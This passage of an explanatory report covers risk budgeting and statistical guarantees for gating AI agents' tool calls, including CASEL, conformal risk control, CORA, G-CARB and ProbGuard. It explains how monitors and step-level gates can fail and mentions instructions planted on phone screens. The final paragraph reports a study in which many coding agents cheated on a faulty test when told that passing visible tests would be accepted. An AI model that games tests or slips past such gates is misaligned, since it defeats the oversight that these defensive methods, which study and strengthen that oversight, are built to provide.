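Wrong actions stayed far below the budget in every case, but each chosen budget was larger than the error rate from answering every question, so a system that never deferred would also have met it. The fixed 15% budget on MMLU-Pro is a better test because answering every question would slightly exceed it. Under that budget, the system acted on 29.8% of questions and acted wrongly on 0.6% of all questions.

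GPQA and MuSR, the two smallest datasets, have high error rates, and the system deferred all their questions at every fixed budget up to 30%. Even with its very large chosen budget, the system acted on MuSR in only two of ten random splits of the data.

With a 10% budget, the system deferred everything on all four datasets that Wang and colleagues report for that level. It would have done so even if every past answer had been right, because the formula subtracts an allowance for luck. Even with 512 similar debates, that allowance is nearly 8 points, so the result can't exceed about 92%, and a 10% budget requires 95%.

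The shop would have the same problem on a larger scale. To reach 99.375%, the formula would need about 77,000 similar past refunds, all correct, which would take more than four years to accumulate at 50 a day. An exact calculation for error-free records would need about 960 for the same level of assurance, so much of the difficulty comes from this formula.

Wang and colleagues also tuned an ordinary confidence threshold to act on the same share of questions as their system, and the two were almost equally accurate on the four datasets they compared. The advantage of their method is that a user can state the budget beforehand, but its guarantee holds only if similar-looking debates have similar chances of being right.

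The shop can still use confidence as an extra reason for review. Low confidence would send a refund to the clerk, but high confidence would never raise the cap or cancel a review that the amount requires. An attacker who inflated the agent's confidence might avoid an extra review, but the fixed limits would hold. The shop would still need the random checks in the staged schedule because, as Samani and Atkeson point out, a system that stops checking can't detect when its model gets worse.

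## Can risk be budgeted across many actions?

Judging each refund separately puts no limit on the total loss. If every refund carries an expected loss of $2, none may be worth reviewing, yet 1,000 of them cost the shop $2,000 on average. An organisation could instead treat risk as a budget that it can measure, divide and spend. US defence researchers proposed this for secret documents two decades ago, and a group working on AI agents recently tested a version for tool calls.

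### Tokens for secrets

The traditional rules for classified information, formalized in the Bell-LaPadula model, let a person read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity level and covers all its subject categories. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, argued that this system was broken. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the panel's finding that some military users were avoiding the system, for example by treating drone imagery from Iraq as unclassified and protecting it with improvised procedures.

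JASON wanted the government to begin by deciding how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing each year. The number has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. Agencies would then share information more widely until the risk reached the chosen level, rather than try to minimise risk, which the panel called "the wrong metric".

Risk would be measured in tokens, with one token representing the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. Riskier forms of access would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the panel's view that showing someone a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than giving them a paper copy. According to *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007), the plan was for the government to first measure risk, then cap the risk to any single document,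 and finally cap the expected damage across the whole organisation.

### Pricing one access

JASON gave no formula for the price of an access. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a project of IBM and the Defense Department, supplied one. It is an example of risk-adaptive access control, which estimates the risk of each request when it arrives and weighs that risk against the need for access. Their basic definition is

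risk = value of the information × probability of a leak

The value comes from the document's sensitivity level. Levels usually mark orders of magnitude of damage, so a document at level *d* has the value *a*^*d*. With *a* = 10, a level 5 document is worth 100,000 units.

A leak can happen in two ways. The reader may give in to temptation (P₁) or let something slip by accident (P₂). The combined probability is P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂. To find P₁, the system first computes a temptation index from the document's level *d* and the reader's clearance *s*:

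T = a^(*d* − *s*) / (m − *d*)

Here m is a level so sensitive that no machine should decide on access. The index rises with the document's value and falls with the reader's clearance. An S-shaped curve then turns it into a probability:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − mid)))

The constant "mid" is the temptation at which a leak is 50% likely, and k sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

P₂ is the chance of an accidental leak minus the part of that chance the organisation will accept, given how much the reader needs the information. If the chance is 20% and the organisation accepts half of it, P₂ is 10%. If a document falls into several categories, the system uses the largest result.

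Suppose a reader with clearance 4 requests a level 5 document, and P₂ is zero because the reader's work clearly requires the subject. With the paper's example settings (a = 10, m = 11, k = 1, mid = 3), the calculation is:

1. T = 10^(5 − 4) / (11 − 5) = 1.667.
2. P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^1.333) = 20.86%.
3. Risk = 0.2086 × 100,000 = 20,860 units.

The system has two boundaries rather than a single cutoff. It allows any access below the soft boundary and refuses any above the hard boundary. Between them are bands, each with its own safeguards, such as closer auditing, a sandbox or a deduction from the reader's risk budget. The table applies invented boundaries of 10,000 and 50,000 units to three readers of the same document.

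| Reader's clearance | Chance of a leak | Risk in units | Bell-LaPadula | Risk bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 100% | 100,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | 20.9% | 20,860 | Refuse | Allow with safeguards |
| 5 | 5.6% | 5,555 | Allow | Allow |

### Dividing the total

Cheng and colleagues suggested giving each user a risk budget that works like a credit limit. For an access between the two boundaries, the system would deduct the risk above the soft boundary from the user's budget, so the reader with clearance 4 would use 10,860 units. Managers would compare what each user achieved with the risk they used, and adjust the limits accordingly.

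The paper states that the organisation's total risk would always stay below the sum of these limits. That is wrong if accesses below the soft boundary don't count against the limits. The reader with clearance 5 could open 100 such documents, with an expected damage of 555,500 units, and use none of their limit. The prototype avoided this problem by deducting the full risk of every query. It ran inside System S, an experimental IBM system for analysing large streams of data. Users stated the most risk they would take on a query, and the software looked for ways to answer it within that amount. The prototype showed that a computer could do the accounting, but it did not show that the scores predicted leaks.

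The organisation could also let users trade risk units, so that someone with an urgent reason to see a document could buy units from colleagues who had no good use for theirs. Molloy and colleagues compared trading with fixed budgets in a simulation, using invented benefits and damages because they had no real data on leaks. With an auction, employees used 92–95% of the risk the organisation was prepared to take, compared with about 15% under fixed budgets. Under fixed budgets, many employees had too few units for the access they wanted, while others had units left over. A simulated Bell-LaPadula system, which has no cap on total risk, produced more benefit than the market but much more harm.

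The simulation supports moving tokens to where people need them. It is weaker evidence that the token prices would be right, because the simulation was designed so that every estimated risk fell within one standard deviation of the true risk. It also left out part of JASON's proposal, in which managers grant tokens on request, because that was hard to simulate.

A market also creates new ways to cheat. An employee could hoard tokens to block colleagues, or a foreign intelligence service could pay for an employee's tokens. Molloy and colleagues propose tying wages to the organisation's total gain and raising prices for anyone who stockpiles tokens. Wages don't motivate an AI agent, so a shop that wanted a market would have to let its departments trade instead.

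### Objections and adoption

The most common criticism is that the scores are made up. Molloy and colleagues cite an essay by Cybenko, *Why Johnny Can't Evaluate Security Risk*, as its usual source. They reply that every access rule rests on a guess about who will misuse information, and that a number makes the guess explicit. This is a fair defence of making estimates, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is right. The researchers chose the constant "mid" by intuition, and if it were 2 instead of 3, the access in the example would use 41,740 units, twice as many. Their example settings also give the most trusted reader a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, or nearly five leaks for every 100 such readings.

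Molloy and colleagues also argue that a limit on tokens bounds the damage even if the risk calculations are inaccurate. But if the true risks are three times the estimates, the expected damage can reach three times the intended limit without exceeding the limit on tokens. Actual damage can be even higher, because the budget counts each access at its average damage. The access in the example uses 20,860 units of the budget, but a leak would do 100,000 units of damage.

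Wrong labels also distort how much of the risk budget each access uses. Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, in *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, note that an overcautious label makes access use too much. With the formula above, labelling a level 5 document as level 6 would make it use 48 times as much of the budget for a reader with clearance 5. Clark and colleagues propose replacing the fixed label with a probability distribution that can change over time. The target of an air strike, for instance, is far more sensitive an hour before the strike than an hour after it.

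Auditors also can no longer simply ask whether a given person may read a given document, because the answer depends on how much budget that person has left. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* (2010) warns that malicious users may do damage before anyone takes mitigating steps.

There is little evidence that organisations have adopted risk budgeting. IBM applied in 2007 for a patent on dividing an organisation's risk among its users and received a later version, *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2017), but a patent doesn't show that anyone used the method. Secrecy News had pointed out early on that JASON ignored the bureaucratic interests that the existing system served.

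The use of risk signals in individual decisions did spread. *Situational Awareness based Risk-Adapatable Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Lee, Vanickis and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Google's BeyondCorp, which checks the user and the device at each request, even inside the company's own network. The paper also lists the practical deployment of risk-adaptive access control as an open research question. None of these works describes an organisation that runs on tradable risk tokens.

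Research continues with more modest aims. In *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense*, Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2026) calculate how much risk remains after a user logs in and which permissions a system could withdraw to reduce it. They leave the choice to administrators because risk and lost functionality have no common scale.

### CASEL

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the product of probability and damage to agents' tool calls. CASEL is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and sets how much checking each proposed call should get. It needs estimates of p, the chance that the call is wrong (calibrated on past cases), and c, the consequence if it is wrong (on a scale from 0 to 1). The consequence score starts from a fixed severity for the tool and rises with the size of the action, so a $400 refund can score higher than a $6 refund, unlike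 in Cisco's design.

CASEL then compares the cost of several ways to proceed. It can run the call directly, verify it with an automatic check, try it first in a sandbox, or ask a person to approve it. For each option, it calculates

cost = γ × p × c + λk + μq

where γ is the share of errors that would remain after the check, k is the computing cost and q is the burden on people. The weights λ and μ set how much those two costs matter. This extends the earlier rule for a single review to a choice among several checks.

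The available checks depend on whether an action can be undone. A sandbox is suitable only for a change that the system can undo or rehearse, which rules out paying a refund. Human approval is available only for actions that are irreversible or that someone would have to compensate for afterwards. The direct and verified routes are available for every action.

The table shows three calls by the refund agent, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The consequences are invented, and the other values are from the simulation, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015. CASEL picks the lowest cost in each row.

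| Call | Consequence | Direct | Verify | Sandbox | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Change a delivery address | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.045 | **0.042** | – |
| Pay a large refund | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.087 | – | **0.060** |

A gate that looked only at uncertainty would treat all three calls alike.

#### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with 20 random seeds. Each seed had 40,000 actions for calibration and 6,000 test episodes of 20 actions each. Of the test actions, 58% only read data, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. The researchers counted an episode as harmful if it included a failed action with a consequence of 0.45 or more. Without any checks, 32.76% of episodes were harmful.

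All the methods below had the same checks available and used the same amount of computing on them. The first three rank actions by a single score and give the highest-ranked actions the strongest check their reversibility allows.

| Method | Harmful episodes | Average harm per episode | Episodes with no failed action | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by probability of error | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
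| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a budget per episode | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.82% | 4.3% |

Taking consequence into account cut harmful episodes by more than half. Slightly fewer episodes were free of errors, because the checks moved away from frequent but minor mistakes. The simple product score had even fewer harmful episodes than CASEL, but it needed 45% more approvals.

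Whether those extra approvals are worth paying for depends on how the shop counts harm. The shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day across 50 episodes. At the simulated rates, the product score would send 126 of those calls for approval and CASEL would send 87, so the 39 extra approvals would cost $78 a day at $2 each. The product score would also prevent 0.6 more harmful episodes a day, which is worth $240 if each one costs $400. But if a consequence of 1 stands for a $400 loss, the difference in average harm is worth only about $60 a day. The product score prevents more of the serious failures, though it lets through more small ones.

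Zhang and colleagues simulated the checks by assuming that verification removes 58% of errors, a sandbox 85% and human approval 96%. When they allowed CASEL only verification, the share of harmful episodes rose to 15.53%, and they conclude that matching the check to an action's reversibility accounts for most of the gain. That conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the other two checks catch far more errors than verification. Real checks can catch far fewer errors than the simulation assumed, as GPT-4 did when it judged plans for rearranging blocks.

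Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulation with every check half as effective. The share of harmful episodes rose to 21.0% with CASEL and 24.3% with the ranking by probability of error, so CASEL's lead shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 3.3. The simulation is therefore better evidence for which methods work better than for how much harm any of them would prevent.

In another test, the user's intention was unclear in 10% of actions. Verification and sandboxes can't fix this kind of error, because a call can run perfectly and still not be what the user wanted. When CASEL could ask the user, harmful episodes fell from 19.1% to 8.4%. This result also depends on an assumption the researchers made, that asking a question removes 95% of such errors.

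### Why the episode budget backfired

In each episode, the version with a budget kept a running total of p × c for the actions it ran directly. If another action would have taken the total above 0.08, that action had to go through a check.

Suppose the refund agent makes nine order lookups in a row, each with an expected harm of 0.01. The first eight use up the budget, so the ninth needs a check even though it is no more dangerous than the first. That check reduces expected harm by 0.0058. The same check on the change of address, which has an expected harm of 0.06, would reduce it by 0.035, six times as much.

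The comparison held total computation constant, so checks on harmless late actions left less for risky ones. To stay within that limit, the version with the budget had to penalize all checks more heavily (a λ of 0.02 instead of about 0.012). It sent 4.3% of actions for approval, half as many as ordinary CASEL, and harmful episodes rose from 7.02% to 11.82%. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of budgets, and none did better than ordinary CASEL with the same amount of computation.

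The fixed budgets in the token simulation had a similar weakness. An easy episode leaves part of its budget unused while a difficult one runs out, and the unused part cannot be transferred. Ordinary CASEL has no budget, but it gives risk the same weight in every episode, so it checks the actions where checking prevents the most harm.

### When the guarantees hold

The ledger comes with a mathematical guarantee. The expected harm from actions that run directly stays within the budget if two conditions hold:

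- The amount charged for each of these actions is at least its true expected harm, given everything known at that step.
- The charges in an episode never add up to more than the budget.

The expected total harm is at most the budget because it is the sum of the actions' expected harms, each of these is at most the action's charge, and the charges add up to at most the budget. This holds even if the errors aren't independent.

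The second condition is easy to enforce, but the first failed in the simulation. The charge was below the true expected harm for 54% of the actions that ran directly. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because calibrated estimates are right only on average, and many are too low for the particular action. Actual harm from these actions exceeded a budget of 0.08 by 2% and a budget of 0.04 by 10%. The ledger also left out about half of all harm, which came from actions that went wrong despite a check.

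CASEL also has an optional threshold, which Zhang and colleagues left out of the main comparison and tested separately. It lets an action run directly only if p × c is low enough. To choose the threshold, the designers look at n past actions that would have run directly and calculate their average loss, R. They accept a threshold if

R + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest average loss they will tolerate, K is the number of thresholds they try, and δ is the chance they accept that the guarantee fails. The square root is an allowance for luck in the sample. The guarantee needs several conditions:

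- The designers fix the scoring method and the candidate thresholds before they draw the test records.
- The records are independent and come from the same mix of actions that the agent will propose in use. Actions in one episode influence each other, so each episode may supply only one record.
- The designers did not use the same records to calibrate the scores.
- The test covers exactly the actions that the complete system would run directly.

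The true average loss never exceeded the limit in the simulation, but the rule was very cautious. With 40,000 records and a δ of 10%, the allowance for luck was about 0.010, and the lowest limit the rule could certify was 0.014. The true loss under the corresponding threshold was 0.0035, a quarter of that limit. With 160,000 records, the lowest certifiable limit fell to 0.009.

The shop would need more than two years to collect 40,000 records at 50 episodes a day. If a consequence of 1 stands for $400, a limit of 0.014 still allows an average loss of $5.60 per action, which is more than the cost of a review. The next section covers conformal methods, which aim for a weaker guarantee, on the expected loss.

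### Uses for a budget

A budget can cap the shop's total exposure if it counts something the shop can observe. Suppose a ledger records an expected loss of $2 for each $400 payout, based on an error rate of 0.5%, and the agent is stopped when the total reaches $100. The agent can then make 50 payouts. If the true error rate is 5%, the expected loss from those payouts is $1,000, not the $100 in the ledger. The $5,000 daily limit on payouts avoids this problem because it counts the money paid out and doesn't rely on an estimated error rate.

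Counting is most useful when harm builds up across actions. Reading one customer's address is part of a normal refund, but an agent that reads 10,000 addresses in a day may be copying the customer list. A limit on the number of records read would catch this even if a rule applied to each read separately would allow it. Cheng and colleagues describe the same problem with secrets, where a collection can be more sensitive than any document in it. CASEL's negative result is not evidence against such a limit, because its simulation calculated the damage in an episode as the sum of separate losses and so had no harm of this kind.

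When the agent's mistakes use up the error budget described earlier, the shop can also review the agent. At an error rate of 0.5%, the shop should expect seven or eight wrong payouts a month. If the clerk has already found eight by the 12th, something has probably changed. For example, the shop may have added a product line that the agent handles incorrectly. The clerk's time is better spent finding the cause than checking every harmless lookup for the rest of the month.

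The shop could also give expected losses more weight as the budget runs down, instead of waiting until it is spent. If it counted each expected dollar of loss as two, the error rate at which a $400 refund needs a review would fall from 0.625% to about 0.31%. The extra reviews would go to the refunds with the highest expected losses, regardless of episode. But a wrong refund would still go through if its estimated chance of error were very low.

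## What do probabilistic guarantees promise, and when do they fail?

An estimated chance of error can be wrong, and so can any threshold or budget that depends on it. Conformal risk control avoids part of this problem by setting the threshold directly from past cases, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the expected loss on a new case then stays at or below a chosen level, provided the new case resembles the past ones in a precise sense.

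### Choosing the threshold

The shop could apply the method to its refund agent as follows:

1. Collect refunds that the agent proposed in the past, and give each one a risk score. The scores can come from any model or formula, as long as the shop fixes it beforehand.
2. Have the clerk label each refund as harmful or acceptable.
3. For each possible threshold, count the harmful refunds that score at or below it. A gate with that threshold would have let them through.
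4. Add one to the count, as if the next refund will be harmful and get through.
5. Divide by the number of past refunds plus one, and choose the loosest threshold at which the result meets the target.

Suppose the gate would have let through k harmful refunds out of n past refunds, and the target is α. The condition is then (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. With 499 past refunds and a 1% target, k + 1 can be at most 5, so the gate may let through at most four harmful refunds. The numbers in this table are invented.

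| Threshold | Past refunds let through | Harmful ones among them | (k + 1) / 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 310 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 420 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 490 | 9 | 2.0% |

The shop would choose 0.4 and send every refund with a higher score to the clerk.

The shop can't meet a target of 0.1% with 499 cases. Even if no harmful refund got through, the result would be 1/500, or 0.2%. The shop needs at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, it would meet the target only if no harmful refund got through, which would give 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

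The proof depends on the added case. If the shop already knew how the next refund would turn out, it could choose the loosest threshold that lets through at most five harmful refunds among all 500. The proof assumes exchangeability: shuffling the 500 refunds would not change their joint distribution. The new refund is therefore equally likely to be any of the 500, and the chance that it is one of the five is at most 1%. Because the shop doesn't know how the new refund will turn out, it counts it as a harmful one that gets through and allows only four among the old ones. The resulting threshold is never looser than the one it would have chosen knowing the outcome, so it lets through no more harm.

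The loss can also be an amount of money, as long as it has a maximum. With a $400 cap and a target of $2 per refund, the shop adds $400 to its total past losses, divides by n + 1, and checks that the result is at most $2. With 499 past refunds, the losses from those the gate would have let through can total up to $600. Raising the cap to $4,000 would mean collecting at least 1,999 cases, so a tight fixed limit also reduces the number of cases the statistical method needs.

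### An average over shops and refunds

After 499 error-free refunds, the rule of three sets an upper limit of about 0.6% on the error rate, while the conformal method can meet a 0.2% target. The conformal method needs less evidence because its guarantee is weaker. The rule of three and CASEL's threshold limit the chance that the shop is relying on a misleading sample, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the conformal expectation is over both the past cases and the new one, so lucky and unlucky samples average out.

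If many shops each calibrate a gate on their own 499 refunds with a 1% target, their true rates of harmful passes will average 1%, provided that no two scores are equal and errors are common enough for the threshold to matter. But about 44% of the shops will have a true rate above 1%, and about 3% will have one above 2%. A shop can't tell from its calibration whether its true rate is above the target, and it keeps the same threshold until it recalibrates.

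The same spread appeared when Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of the pixels that showed a polyp. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the method missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the miss rate must have exceeded 10% in many of the divisions.

The guarantee also does not cover a single refund or a single day. Even if the shop's true rate is exactly 1%, on about one day in eleven the gate will let through at least two harmful refunds out of 50 proposed, a rate of 4% or more. The average combines all kinds of refund, so partial returns could have a much higher rate than simple ones. The 1% is also a share of all proposed refunds, so if the gate lets half of them through, up to 2% of those that run may be harmful on average.

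### CORA

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian computes a risk score from the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action. Conformal risk control sets a threshold for this score, and actions that score above it go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which can abort the action, ask the user to confirm it or tell the agent to reconsider. Another rule, Goal-Lock, freezes the user's goal at the start and treats all text on the screen as evidence rather than instructions.

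On 1,075 held-out steps, the Guardian's gate let 90.0% of steps run, and 2.4% of all steps were harmful and ran, well within the 5% target. With the Diagnostician switched on, the complete system ran 93.3% of steps, and the harmful share rose to 5.7%, above the target. The complete system ran 36 more steps than the gate alone, including 35 more harmful ones. The guarantee applied only to the gate, but the Diagnostician could release actions that the gate had stopped. Feng and colleagues could have avoided this by calibrating the complete system, which met the target at thresholds of 0.8 or lower, whereas the method chose 0.95 for the gate.

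A better scorer lets more actions through for the same target. Without Goal-Lock, the method had to lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.38 to stay within the 5% target. The conformal guarantee also holds for a poor scorer, but a poor scorer will interrupt the user more often.

Feng and colleagues also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign tasks. The harmful tasks are split equally among requests to misuse the phone, instructions planted on the screen, and mistakes by the agent. The results below are for the harmful tasks.

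| System | Steps that ran and were harmful, share of all steps | Steps that ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no guard | 0.4% | 37.5% |
| AutoGLM, no guard | 3.6% | 44.4% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.3% | 46.5% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.4% | 47.5% |
| CORA | 4.4% | 79.8% |

The last column, which the paper calls "goal achievement", counts the steps that ran, whether or not the agent finished the task. CORA's main advantage here is that it let more actions run. Its harm rate was no lower than that of the unguarded AutoGLM agent, although its rate per executed step was somewhat lower, at 5.3% against 6.4%. In a small test of ordinary phone tasks, CORA completed 8 of 20 and AutoGLM 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

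Phone-Harm can't be used to confirm or refute the guarantee. Its tasks were written separately from the data used to set the threshold, so the two sets aren't exchangeable. On MobileRisk, another outside benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

### How harmless steps hide a harmful one

CORA bounds the share of steps that are harmful, but the shop's customers care about whole episodes. If the refund agent makes 20 calls in every episode and one is always a wrong payout, 5% of its steps are harmful, so it would meet a 5% target even though every customer gets a wrong refund. With another 80 needless lookups in each episode, it would meet a 1% target.

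*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system can meet any target α for the rate of harmful steps while any larger share p of its episodes ends in harm. In the proof, each episode has K steps, where K is at least 1/α, and only the last step can be harmful, with probability p. The rate of harmful steps within any episode is then at most 1/K, which meets the target.

Their alternative applies conformal risk control to whole episodes. A ledger lists kinds of harm, such as sending private data out of the organisation or making a payment that an attacker requested. The gate ends an episode before the first action whose score exceeds the threshold. The loss is 1 if any listed harm happened before that point and 0 otherwise. To choose the threshold, the designers replay recorded episodes and check where each threshold would have stopped them. Only whole episodes need to be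 exchangeable, so the steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on 984 recorded AgentDojo episodes from each of two small models. They randomly split the episodes into calibration and test halves 200 times. The table compares step-level and episode-level control.

| Model and target | Harmful episodes, no guard | Harmful episodes, step-level control | Harmful episodes, episode-level control | Episodes stopped, episode-level control | Tasks completed, episode-level control |
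|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

Step-level control kept the step rate below its target in all four settings, but in three of them it prevented no more harmful episodes than no guard at all. Yu and colleagues tested their own version of step-level control, not CORA itself. The step-level gate received only the proposed action, while the episode-level gate also received earlier records, so the extra information may explain some of the difference.

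Episode-level control met every target on average, but it greatly reduced task completion. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a guard and 16.8% under the 5% target. With Qwen3, the guard stopped almost every episode at the same target.

The episode-level figures in the table come from a gate that scored a random selection of earlier records. The full G-CARB method instead selects records that link a private source to the proposed action. On AgentDojo it did about as well as the random gate. It did better on leaks that Yu and colleagues constructed for the purpose. There it stopped every leak and no harmless episodes, while the random gate also stopped two-thirds of the harmless ones.

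The guarantee requires that the loss never fall when the designers loosen the threshold. Suppose the agent pays a wrong refund and reverses it two steps later. If the ledger counted only the final balance, a looser threshold could reduce the loss by giving the agent time to correct itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. Yu and colleagues therefore keep every harm in the ledger, even if the agent later repairs it.

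The guarantee also covers only what the ledger records. Nobody has independently checked the ledger's labels, and its exact matching could miss a secret the agent paraphrased.

### Two histories with the same score

Yu and colleagues' second result is that the gate must treat a harmful episode and a harmless one alike if it receives the same scores for both up to the critical action.

Suppose that a fifth of one kind of refund request comes from customers who have already received a replacement. The gate's scores ignore the replacement record, so these requests score the same as the legitimate ones. If the gate passes a share q of all requests, harmful passes make up 0.2 × q of all requests. To keep that at or below 5%, q can be at most 25%, so the gate must also stop at least 75% of the legitimate requests.

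If a share p of the matching cases is harmful and the target is α, the gate must stop at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones. More calibration data can't lower this minimum, but adding the replacement record to the score could.

Yu and colleagues used constructed leaks to test a gate that traces private data by its labels. They disguised the copied text and set the gate's threshold with the labels in place. When they then removed the labels, the gate missed every leak. A gate calibrated on well-labelled records could fail in the same way when another program starts to supply the data without labels.

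### ProbGuard's predictions

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how the rest of a run will go. An expert describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often past runs moved from one state to another, and the frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The software uses the chain to calculate the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes if this chance falls below a threshold.

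Suppose the refund agent has not yet checked whether an item came back. In past runs, its next step from this state was to keep reading 80% of the time, to check the return 16% of the time and to pay without checking 4% of the time. If u is the chance that it eventually pays without checking, then u = 0.04 + 0.8u, which gives u = 20%. The chance of staying safe is 80%, so a monitor with a threshold of 90% would intervene and one with a threshold of 70% would not.

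Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested household tasks in a simulator with an agent that used GPT-4o mini.

| Response below the threshold | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings reduced unsafe runs by about two-thirds and preserved most of the agent's usefulness. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs much further, but it left at least 87% of runs safe but unsuccessful. If the chain were exact, stopping the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90% would keep the risk of harm in any run to 10% or less. This 10% limit doesn't apply to warnings, because the agent continues afterwards and may behave in ways that the recorded runs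 don't show.

ProbGuard also has an error bound. With enough past runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the calculated probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that each household task would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for this bound to hold. They used 30, so it doesn't apply to the results in the table. Even with enough runs, the bound would cover only errors from limited sampling. If the chosen facts left out something important, such as whether a pan was already smoking, the calculated risk could be wrong however many runs the model learned from.

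Dantas and colleagues cite the two-thirds reduction in their review and add that such guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. A test on self-driving software also suggests that the probabilities are not accurate enough to take literally. The monitor raised false alarms in 75% of checks on safe drives at a threshold of 0.5, and in 100% at 0.7.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Exchangeability fails when the mix of cases changes. In the earlier example, the error rate rose from about 0.5% to 1.4% when partial returns grew from 5% to 20% of requests. If those errors are the harmful refunds that the gate lets through, a threshold that met a 0.5% target before the change would miss it afterwards.

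The shop can correct for a change like this by giving past partial returns more weight. If 25 of its 499 cases are partial returns, each should count about four times and each simple return about 0.84 times. The estimate then relies heavily on those 25 cases, and the weighted sample is only about as informative as 338 equally weighted cases. The correction also assumes that each kind of return is as risky as before. CORA uses similar weights for changes in the mix of phone apps, but Feng and colleagues don't claim that the weights restore the exact guarantee.

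*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) extends this approach to gradual change, or drift. The method scores a whole run, gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, and becomes more cautious when few past runs are similar. In the paper's most realistic test, a program retrieved passages, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. Halfway through, the tasks became much harder. The target was for the system to accept a failed run on at most 8% of all tasks.

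| Method | Accepted failures after the change, share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores only the final answer | 35.5% |
| Scores whole runs, fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% |

ToolChain-CRC met the target by intervening in 86.4% of tasks. It accepted the other 13.6%, including failed runs that made up 5.5% of all tasks. About 40% of accepted runs therefore failed, so a user who received an answer would have had little reason to trust it. The test used no language model, and Opoku and Banahene list trials with deployed agents as future work.

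Opoku and Banahene's theorem for drift adds an allowance to the target, based on how far the new runs have moved from the old ones and how quickly risk changes with that distance. The user has to estimate both. In another simulation, the median allowance for drift and limited data was 67.5 percentage points. Added to an 8% target, the resulting bound rules out very little, although the measured rate of accepted failures was only 0.3%. Opoku and Banahene sensibly treat a large allowance as a warning to collect new data or send more cases to people.

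### New models and new instructions

Weighting old cases can't correct for a model update, because the old model produced all of them. Replaying the recorded episodes shows where the gate would have stopped the old model, but the new one may propose different actions from the first step. The shop would have to run the new model on its saved requests, label the results and choose a new threshold. It would again need at least 999 cases for a 0.1% target.

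A small change in the instructions can matter as much as a new model. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so code could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A threshold set before that sentence was added would have been based on very different proposals.

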